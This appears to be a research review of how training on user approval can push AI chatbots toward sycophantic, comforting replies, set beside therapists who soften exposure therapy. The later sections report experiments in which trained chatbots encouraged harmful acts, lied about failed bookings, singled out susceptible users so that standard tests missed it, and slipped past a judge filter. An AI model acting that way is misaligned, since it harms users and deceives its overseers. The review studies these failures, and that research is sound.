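The best-known experiments on AI advice concern quarrels, not therapy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 2,405 people in total and analysis plans registered in advance. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint covered only the first two, with 1,604 people, and the main results of those two are the same in the published version.

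In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person in the participant's role to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns, and the model either took their side or disapproved.

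People who received replies endorsing their side were more convinced that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

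Yet they rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. In the live conversations, the difference in quality was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. This gap is modest, but if repairing the relationship was the better course, they preferred the worse replies.

It is less certain that the comforting response was the less useful one in the live conversations. Nobody outside the conflict had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral reply, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Participants therefore chose between support and criticism, and their ratings could reflect a dislike of blame as much as a liking for agreement.

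In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had two hundred people each discuss contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version of a model. One version was ordinary, and the others were instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to flatter mildly or to flatter strongly. The accuracy-first version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. It also scored lower on respect, although it was instructed to be respectful.

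The flattering versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one and were far less reliable. On a test where a simulated user keeps pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. If this pattern in ratings holds more generally, a blunt model would get higher ratings by becoming as agreeable as an ordinary chatbot, but might not gain more by becoming much more agreeable than that.

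It is also unclear how much the less popular version helped, because when 198 other people used the four versions to get feedback on their emails, the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. Naveed and Fain also could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or its tone. The distinction matters for therapy because a good therapist can hold firm about the exercise and still be warm about how frightening it is.

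### Does the popular response help later?

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral AI, a challenging AI, or no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. The topics included choices a friend might question, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

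People with the affirming AI felt better after the conversations and found them more helpful than people with the neutral or challenging AI did. They also felt more understood, and the gap between them and the neutral group widened over the three weeks. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

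The affirming AI earned better ratings but produced no measurable lasting benefit, and it may have done slight social harm. The challenging AI did not improve emotional wellbeing either. The trial gives a reason to distrust the ratings, but it doesn't show that challenging people is good for them. Challenge in general may be the wrong thing to test, because exposure works by having the client do something specific, and a model that only argues with her leaves out that step.

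In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels and choose one to continue with. The affirming AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Nearly half of the participants chose a different AI, so the preference for comfort is far from universal.

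People can also like a chatbot that challenges them. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that questions users' beliefs about a breakup. A week after one session, users' distress had fallen more than that of people who had only filled in assessments. An exploratory follow-up at one month suggested a smaller advantage. Users rated the chatbot well for empathy and trust, although some found its directness uncomfortable. The trial didn't test whether a purely sympathetic chatbot would have worked as well.

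### What Claude users gave a thumbs-up

Experiments tell participants to rate responses, whereas users of a real chatbot choose whether to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, where some of the team worked. They used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the model, or act against their own values.

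Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, most often through sycophantic validation. Some other patterns have less to do with comfort, such as Claude writing every message a user sends to a romantic partner.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential.

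The pattern changed for some users who had already acted, such as those who sent messages Claude had drafted and then said they regretted it. Conversations showing that users had acted against their values got a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. But when users had come to believe something false, the share was still above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed. The first result is weaker than it looks, because the classifiers often identified the harm from expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up.

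Rated conversations are also an unrepresentative sample. Sharma and colleagues think they may contain a disproportionate share of problematic conversations, and the mix can change over time. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users will complain about them, and emotional conversations will make up more of those that are rated. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a firmer reply.

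Voluntary ratings can even suggest a preference that users don't have. Suppose 1,000 users get a soothing reply and 1,000 get a firm one, and 700 in each group are satisfied. After the soothing reply, 5% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up. After the firm one, only 2% do, because many have put down their phones to do the exercise. In both groups, 5% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The soothing reply then gets 35 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, or 70% approval, while the firm one gets 14 and 15, or 48%. These numbers are invented, but a developer who saw only the clicks could not rule out a similar effect.

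Developers don't have to train on raw clicks, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model (they call it a preference model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering responses and sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had the reward model pick the best response from larger and larger samples. If the model favoured disempowering responses, it should have picked them more often as the samples grew.

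Disempowering responses did not become much more or less common. The reward model did not favor them, as users' clicks suggest people do, but it did not penalize them either. The AI grader that classified the responses was inconsistent, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, users' preferences do not automatically carry over to a reward model, because developers choose its training data and what they ask raters to look for.

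### Expected disapproval and actual ratings

Therapists often act on the disapproval they expect from clients. The evidence on alliance and drop-out suggests that they overestimate it, so showing them how clients actually respond might help. A reward model, however, learns from ratings that people actually gave. If those people preferred the soothing reply, there is no false belief about them to correct, and the training is working as its developers intended. In this respect, drift could be harder to fix in a model than in a therapist.

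A reward model also scores responses that nobody has rated, and it can make a mistake there much like the therapist's. Suppose most of its training comparisons come from people who asked about quarrels and liked having the AI take their side. It may then give a high score to a soothing reply for the client with panic disorder, even if people in her position would have rated a firm reply higher.

She might rate a firm reply differently from the participants in the AI experiments, because a therapist has explained to her why the exercise works and she has agreed to do it. Cheng and colleagues' participants described a quarrel to a model, which told some of them they were in the wrong. None of these AI experiments tested how people rate a firm reply that holds them to a treatment they have already chosen. That would be the closest test of the comparison with therapy, and the clinical evidence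 gives some reason to expect that people would rate firmness higher there.

People's preferences may also depend on when they are asked. A client might give a firm reply a thumbs-down during a panic attack but, after the treatment has worked, call it the most useful thing anyone said to her. Evidence that improvement can strengthen the therapeutic alliance makes this plausible.

People would not always rate a comforting response lower if they were asked later. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the affirming AI was still getting better ratings in the third week, although participants were rating each new conversation as it ended, not how earlier advice had turned out. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs also kept approving of its responses. Developers could collect feedback later, but it would correct the first impression only if users could see what the advice did for them. Clients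 with panic disorder often can, since a client knows whether she has started taking the stairs again. But someone whose chatbot talked them out of apologising to a friend may never find out what the apology would have done.

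## How could rewarding liked responses cause drift?

In the experiments on AI advice, people liked the comforting response only modestly more, and many preferred a different one. A modest preference can still change a model a lot, because RLHF does not just copy the proportions in which raters vote. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when RLHF makes a behaviour more common. The paper studies agreement with users' false beliefs, but its main theorem holds for any behaviour that researchers can score, including comforting someone who needs a challenge.

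### What RLHF maximises

Take one prompt, such as the message from the client with panic disorder who wants to hear once more that she is safe. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, π_base(y) the probability under the base policy, and r(y) the reward model's score. RLHF looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(y) under π − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base)

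The first term is the average reward, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the base policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π_base(y)) over the responses the new policy gives. It is zero if the new policy is the same as the base policy. A larger β makes the penalty smaller, which increases the optimisation pressure.

The best policy has a simple form:

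π_β(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β × r(y)), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. It can't make an impossible response possible or reduce the probability of a possible one to zero. This fits the idea of drift, because the model keeps its skills and only changes how often it uses them.

Suppose the base policy comforts the client in 60% of its replies and challenges her in the other 40%, and every comforting reply earns 0.5 more reward than every challenging one. Under the usual model of raters' choices, raters would prefer the comforting reply about 62% of the time. At β = 2, training multiplies the relative weight of comforting replies by exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. The ratio of comforting to challenging replies rises from 60:40 to about 163:40, so the policy now comforts her in about 80% of its replies.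 The table gives the share of comforting replies for this and two other cases.

| Starting share and reward | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, comfort earns 0.5 more | 71% | 80% | 92% |
| 60%, comfort earns 0.5 less | 48% | 36% | 17% |
| 1%, comfort earns 0.5 more | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |

The penalty stops the policy from comforting her every time. Suppose a challenging reply gets a reward of 0 and a comforting one gets 0.5. At β = 2, the base policy then scores 0.30 on the quantity above. A policy that comforts her 80% of the time scores 0.35, but one that always comforts her scores only 0.24.

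If the base policy comforts people half the time, β = 1 would raise that to 62%, the same rate at which raters prefer comfort. β = 4 would raise it to 88%. With enough pressure, a model can comfort people much more consistently than raters choose comfort.

### Which behaviours become more common

Shapira and colleagues' main theorem describes the change in any behaviour. Let g(y) be 1 if a response comforts and 0 if it does not. Then:

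change in average g = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the base policy's responses. So comfort becomes more common exactly when the base policy's comforting replies have a higher average weight, exp(β × r), than its other replies.

If comforting replies happen to be better written and raters like good writing, training will make comforting replies more common even if raters don't value the comfort itself. A developer who finds that a model has become more comforting therefore can't conclude that raters wanted it to be.

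With only two kinds of reply, the formula becomes:

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of comforting replies under the base policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of comforting and challenging replies. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the base policy is evenly split between the two kinds of reply and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind. This is why the model that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7% at β = 2, despite having the same reward as the model that starts at 60%.

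The starting share depends on earlier training, which seems to matter a lot in practice. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after learning from example conversations as at the end of training. Training on preferences, which these developers did without a separate reward model, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

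The theorem allows for this, because rewards can increase or decrease a behaviour and have little room to increase one that is already common. But it means that a chatbot could be very comforting mainly because of the example conversations it was trained on. Other AI models wrote many of those examples, and Yang and colleagues note that these models had themselves been through preference training, so human approval may have had an indirect effect.

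### Weak and strong pressure

When β is small, the change in the share of comforting replies is roughly β × p × (1 − p) × the reward tilt, where the reward tilt is the gap in average reward between the two kinds of reply. In the first row of the table, this predicts a rise of 12 points at β = 1, close to the actual 11. At β = 4 it predicts 48 points, which is impossible from a starting share of 60%. But when β is small enough, comforting replies become more common whenever they receive a higher average reward than the other kind.

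Strong pressure can reverse the direction of drift, because exp(β × r) gives very large weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose 19 in 20 challenging replies score 0, but the other is so kind and well put that it scores 2. Comforting replies all score 0.5, so their average is still higher. If comforting replies start at 60% of the total, their share would rise to 65% at β = 1, then fall to 53% at β = 2 and 7% at β = 4. A few excellent challenging replies could therefore protect a model from drift, provided the base policy sometimes produces them and the reward model scores them highly. Exceptionally soothing replies could instead increase drift.

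These results describe ideal training, with unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real training approximates this, but some evidence suggests that a tilt has more effect as training goes on. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, trained copies of a small model with an AI judge that scored responses by a written rubric. Some rubrics emphasised a value such as supportiveness, and others its opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two groups grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. However, the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to reward agreement, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

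### From raters' choices to a reward tilt

Developers often train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that raters prefer y to y′ is:

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The difference in reward is therefore the log-odds of winning. A reply that wins 62% of the time has odds of 62 to 38, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 0.5.

The reward tilt comes from mixed pairs, in which one reply comforts and the other challenges. Raters' choices between two comforting replies don't directly show whether they prefer comfort to challenge. Shapira and colleagues define raters' bias as the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing reply in a mixed pair. They prove that the reward tilt is positive exactly when this bias is positive, if there are enough choices and they fit the Bradley-Terry model.

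The kind of reply that wins more often can still have the lower average reward, because a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten comforting replies beat a challenging one 60% of the time, but the tenth is so glib that it wins only 1% of the time. Comforting replies still win 54% of the comparisons, yet their average reward is about 0.1 lower. Very weak training pressure would make them slightly rarer. But at β = 1 their share of all replies would rise from 60% to 67%, because training would remove most of the glib replies and favour the other comforting ones.

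Real choices may not fit any single set of scores. For instance, raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that the tilt is still positive if raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. With a bias of 0.5 and all preference probabilities between 10% and 90%, the tilt would still be positive with an average error of up to 4.5 percentage points.

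Users also want different things, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. Suppose a quarter of users rate comforting responses one point higher than challenging ones, and the rest rate them 0.2 points lower. On average, comforting responses then score 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1 points higher, so the model will learn to comfort everyone more, including the majority who prefer to be challenged.

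Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found something similar when they trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. For every 10 percentage points they added to this share, the model sided 3 to 4 points more often with people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be at fault. It did so nearly as much for people who had asked to be told if they were wrong. When no users in training wanted this reassurance, the model changed little.

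### How often do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt toward agreement on factual questions in which the user was mistaken. For example, a user might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and say they think it does. In other prompts, the user doubted the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. They scored all the replies with public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

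Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On most prompts, correcting the user had the higher average reward, so optimisation should make a model do it more often. The share of prompts favouring agreement was similar for three reward models of different sizes and designs, and slightly higher when the user asked "are you sure?".

Next, the researchers tested whether the tilt predicted how a model would change. Like the study of Claude users, they used best-of-N selection, which keeps whichever of N replies the reward model scores highest, so a larger N means more pressure. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This result is not very surprising, since the same reward model supplied both the tilt and the selection, but it does show that a tilt measured on replies written on instruction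 can predict how another model's ordinary replies change.

They also compared a model before and after RLHF and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This could happen even though most prompts tilted towards correction, because training can change agreement more on some prompts than on others. Suppose the reward favours agreement by 0.5 on 35% of prompts, where the base policy agrees 60% of the time, and favours correction by 0.5 on the other 65%, where the base policy agrees only 5% of the time. At β = 2, overall agreement would rise from 24% to 29%, because the second group had little agreement to remove. This is only a possible explanation, and the comparison involved just one pair of models, whose developers may have used a reward model with a different tilt.

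The measured tilt may also partly reflect style. The model was told to support the user's stance in the agreeing replies, which could have made those replies more encouraging or less hedged. Shapira and colleagues did not control for sentiment or length.

Reward models can also differ more than these three did. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often reward models that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one the user suggested. Across five reward models and four sets of questions, the rate ranged from 12% to 87%.

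In the human comparisons, the preference for agreement is fairly small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how far responses in three public datasets validated the user. In many comparisons, the two responses were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 62% in the worked example is therefore a little high but plausible. However, these figures include cases in which the user was right, where the preference was often strongest.

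### Do people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts?

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may think the agreeing reply is more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's mistake and prefer the reply that matches it. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with thumbs-up buttons. The researchers therefore conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than using independent raters does.

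Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data offer some indirect support for the conjecture. On moral or interpersonal claims that the graders considered invalid, real users voting in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers choose as if they had written the request, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. But the datasets also differ in their raters, topics and instructions. Across all claims, the preference for agreement is slightly larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, which is not what one would expect from the conjecture. A proper test would have the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters judge the same pairs of responses.

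Users might reward comforting replies more than paid raters do, or less. A user in the middle of a panic attack wants relief more than a rater does, but a rater who doesn't know about her treatment could easily mistake a firm reply for an unkind one.

### From false beliefs to avoiding discomfort

Shapira and colleagues measured agreement with false beliefs, but a chatbot can let the client skip the exercise without endorsing one. The theorem still applies if g(y) is 1 for replies that avoid a useful but uncomfortable step. However, neither the theorem nor their figure of 30% to 40% shows whether such replies earn more reward. Raters can check whether muscle turns into fat, but they may not know what exposure therapy requires.

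The closest evidence on comfort comes from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how chatbots protect users' self-image. It compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice in existing preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to suggest indirect ways of dealing with it. So raters seem to like a comforting style, but the study did not find that they prefer advice with less substance.

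Raters may also fail to notice when a reply endorses the writer's view of events. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reply to people's posts as either a friend or a therapist. Compared with the model's default replies, the friend endorsed the writer's view more often, while the therapist did so less often and offered other ways to see the events. Ordinary raters rated the two similarly for helpfulness and desirability. They also spotted only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Training on ratings like these would do little or nothing to discourage firmer replies, but it would not do much to preserve them either. If soothing replies had some other quality that raters liked, they could become more common without anyone objecting.

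To measure the tilt directly, researchers could adapt Shapira and colleagues' method. They would collect messages from people partway through treatment and write 64 replies to each that let the person avoid the uncomfortable step and 64 that help them take it. Clinicians would check that the replies helping someone take the step were right for that person. The two sets should be equally warm and equally long, since otherwise the reward model might be responding to tone or length. If the replies that help people take the step scored higher, the theorem would predict less avoidance under weak optimisation.

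### How this compares with relief in therapists

Some psychologists describe learning from rewards with a very similar formula. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* and *Behavioral selection in structured populations* set out a "covariance based law of effect", which in simplified form is:

change in behaviour = k × Cov(behaviour, reinforcer) + other influences

The covariance is across occasions in one person's life, and k is the strength of the reinforcer. Suppose a therapist softens the exercise in some sessions but not others, and feels more relief when they do. The covariance is then positive, so we would expect the therapist to soften it more often, unless other influences such as supervision counteract this. Under weak pressure, a model's behaviour changes by the same rule, with the reward model's score in place of relief.

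The parallel also holds for fixed habits. If a therapist always softens the exercise, the covariance is zero because the behaviour never varies. Similarly, if a base policy comforts 99% of the time, a reward of 0.5 in favour of challenge lowers this only to about 97% at β = 2. Changing the rewards may therefore not be enough to restore a behaviour that has almost disappeared. Developers might first have to make it more common by training on examples of it, much as a supervisor might ask a therapist to try the full exercise once.

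It is less certain that relief drives therapists' behaviour. Becker-Haimes and colleagues propose that clinicians who stop a technique early also miss the drop in their own distress that comes from finishing it. *Therapist Anxious Distress and Avoidance of Implementing Time-Out* partly tests this with a clinical vignette about time-out, in which a parent briefly withdraws attention from a child who misbehaves. Therapists' distress rose as the time-out went on and fell when it ended. Those who were more distressed partway through were no more likely to abandon it, but those who were still distressed at the end were more likely to avoid time-out in future, with the same client and with others. This fits the idea that therapists learn from how a technique leaves them feeling, but it doesn't show that they learn from the relief of stopping early.

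A therapist learns from their own relief, whereas a model's reward comes from the judgements of other people, who may also have feelings about the conversation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under prolonged strain may reward different responses than they otherwise would, whether or not those responses agree with the user. If reading about someone's panic upsets a rater, a soothing reply might relieve the rater as well. If the rater then prefers that reply, the reward model would learn from the choice as it would from any other.

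## Does training on user approval produce drift in experiments?

The mathematics of RLHF shows how a model changes when comforting replies earn more reward. To test whether approval has this effect in practice, researchers have to train models on it and compare their advice before and after. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with a therapy chatbot and simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their experiment is still the closest test of drift, although several later studies have used approval from real people.

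### A therapy chatbot and simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In their therapy-talk setting, the model plays a therapy chatbot. It receives notes about a user and a message in which the user is tempted to do something harmful, such as gamble, drink, steal or hurt someone. Another AI model wrote all 76,800 sets of notes and messages.

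Each round of training went like this:

1. The chatbot answered a batch of messages it had not seen before.
2. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, playing the user, rated each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the answers as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.
4. They adjusted the chatbot's weights with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that can learn from separate good and bad examples. Unlike ordinary RLHF, it doesn't need two responses to the same prompt.

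They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Before training, the chatbot's replies in this setting were almost entirely harmless. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users to give in to temptation and no longer discussed the negative consequences. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling habit is thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and tells her how to keep anyone from noticing.

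The same method produced other harmful behaviour. When simulated users were unsure whether to try something risky, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made the users more likely to go ahead. It also learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Harmful behaviour also increased when Williams and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 models this way, the largest of which has about three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

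But the researchers had written the preference for encouragement into the simulation. In the version about overspending, for example, they wrote in the instructions that the simulated user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". So the experiment can show what training does if people reward this kind of encouragement, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues think it unrealistic that every user would reward it. They expect many people in therapy-like conversations to prefer a difficult truth to validation of something they know is bad for them.

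### When only 2% of users reward encouragement

They therefore ran the experiment again with two kinds of user. Susceptible users, whose notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still wanted encouragement. The other users, whose notes described them as independent, wanted the chatbot to talk them out of it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

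The chatbot could learn to identify susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to tell them apart by colour, and did so faster than when the notes called people gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. When the opening notes and messages were the same for both groups, the chatbot had only the rest of the conversation to go on, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

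This part of the experiment gives the best evidence that the reward caused the change, because the same model, after one course of training, still warned the users who rewarded warnings and stopped warning those who didn't. It also shows that the chatbot could still give good advice. The warnings became rarer than before training, and the replies that replaced them were more agreeable to the users who received them. The experiment therefore meets all four conditions for drift in simulation. The result is much cruder than therapist drift, however, because a therapist who suggests slow breathing isn't urging the client to do anything dangerous.

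Targeting also makes the change hard to detect. If a chatbot's notes record that the client with panic disorder often asks for reassurance and likes getting it, the chatbot might soothe her every time, yet still explain exposure correctly to a psychology student. A developer who tested it with the student's question would find nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models and often found little or no change. When only 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the model's scores did not differ from those of the original model.

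### The reasons the model gave

Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. They gave it two sets of notes on the same user, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, it wrote in its reasoning that he needed the drug to keep his job, then told him to take some. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, its reasoning focused on the dangers of relapse, and it suggested alternatives.

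The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even though training had rewarded only its replies, not its reasoning. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, yet only one of 20 replies advised against taking it.

Therapists who soften exposure also tend to say that they do it for the client's sake. The resemblance may be weaker than it seems, because the researchers pressed the model in their instructions to keep justifying its goals, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. Still, if a chatbot has stopped encouraging exposure, it will probably give a caring explanation when asked why, whatever the real cause.

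### Adding safety data and filtering with a judge

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm while still training on user feedback by mixing in examples from two public datasets meant to teach harmless behaviour. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy-talk fell only slightly. The model's scores on the standard tests improved, however, which made the gain in safety look larger than it was.

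The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge that could veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. They tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the vetoed replies as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was consistently best. In therapy-talk, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful replies, but the chatbot could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

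In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about the failed booking, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The judge often let this through, although its input showed that the booking had failed and its instructions described hiding an error as deceptive.

The booking result is probably the most relevant to therapy, because the replies that passed the filter looked harmless. "Let's take some slow breaths and try the exercise next week" would pass too. If users reward both replies that encourage them to do something harmful and replies that help them avoid something useful, a judge that looks only for harm may remove the first kind and leave the second.

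### Training on real people's approval

Simulated users may not react as people do. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play each of 530 study participants and compared its judgements with theirs. The simulation reproduced the participants' overall ranking of the chatbots, but it predicted a person's individual judgements much less accurately than that person's own other answers did. The simulated users also talked about different things than the real participants did.

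In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on the reactions of real users of Meta's chatbot. Users could press on a response to give it a heart, and did so for about one response in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the hearts, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving the heart predictions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the other two weights at 0.7 and 0.3.

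The versions differed only in the reward, which makes this design close to ideal for showing cause. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without them, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. The most visible change was a more "bubbly" tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model also learned to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

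Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, though only slightly for the 0.1 version, and safety scores fell for both versions. These scores came from reward models trained on the choices of paid annotators, so they don't show whether users got worse help. The reward model for hearts also sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. This is some evidence that real approval can count against a response that is right but unwelcome. But declining a request is quite different from helping someone through a frightening exercise, and Han and colleagues did not measure anything like the latter.

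They chose hearts partly because users whose early conversations had more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, which they took as a sign of longer-term satisfaction. But as the trial of exposure and relaxation for anxious young people showed, attendance can be a poor guide to benefit.

Kirk and colleagues used fuller feedback, from an earlier study in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 chatbots. The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model on these preferences, one on everyone's together and one with adjustments for each person. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two trained versions, the original, and a version given information about the participant in its instructions. One of the four conversation topics was the participant's emotional wellbeing, which had not been a topic in the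 earlier study.

People preferred the two trained models, which were also more sycophantic than the original, wrote more, and did more to build a relationship with the user. So training on real people's approval increased sycophancy here, in a model its developer had already trained on preferences. This is stronger evidence about people than simulated users can provide. But a more sycophantic model can still tell someone to do her exercise, and the study did not measure whether useful advice became rarer.

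### Training for empathy alone

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour et al., 2026) is closer to the subject of therapy. The researchers surveyed 335 people who had had a mental disorder in the past two years, and 62.7% ranked empathy first among five qualities of a therapist. Active listening came second. But the average importance ratings for all five qualities were close, between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5. Safety was not among the qualities people ranked, so the researchers added it as a requirement themselves.

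Simulated patients, rather than the people surveyed, ranked the replies used in training. The researchers turned some of the survey answers into patient profiles and had GPT-5 play the patients. For each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums, they ranked five replies, once for empathy and once for safety. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, on the best and worst replies. One copy learned from the empathy rankings alone, and others learned from both sets of rankings in different ways.

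Different simulated patients, also played by GPT-5, compared the models' replies to 600 new posts. The table gives each model's win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons it won against the six others.

| Model | Empathy | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on empathy rankings only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Trained to copy the most empathic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |
| Trained on both, with safety as an added reward | 77.6% | 62.6% |
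| Trained on both, as equal goals | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Merged from an empathy model and a safety model | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Original Mistral model and GPT-4o (average) | about 17% | about 37% |

The empathy-only model's 47.8% means that it won slightly fewer than half of its comparisons on safety. It doesn't show that more than half of the model's replies were unsafe, because every reply in a comparison could be safe. Win rates also depend on which models are compared, so adding a very safe model would lower the other models' rates.

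The last row is calculated from the others. Win rates in this kind of tournament average 50% if there are no ties, so the two remaining models must have averaged about 37% on safety. That fits Beikzadeh and colleagues' statement that all their training methods improved on these two models. Training on empathy alone therefore appears to have made the model somewhat safer, and training on both made it safer still. This is a missed gain rather than drift, because nothing useful became rarer than before.

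The missed gain could still matter to a developer who chooses between finished models by asking patients what they value most. The empathy-only model would win easily on those priorities, although the jointly trained model does better on safety.

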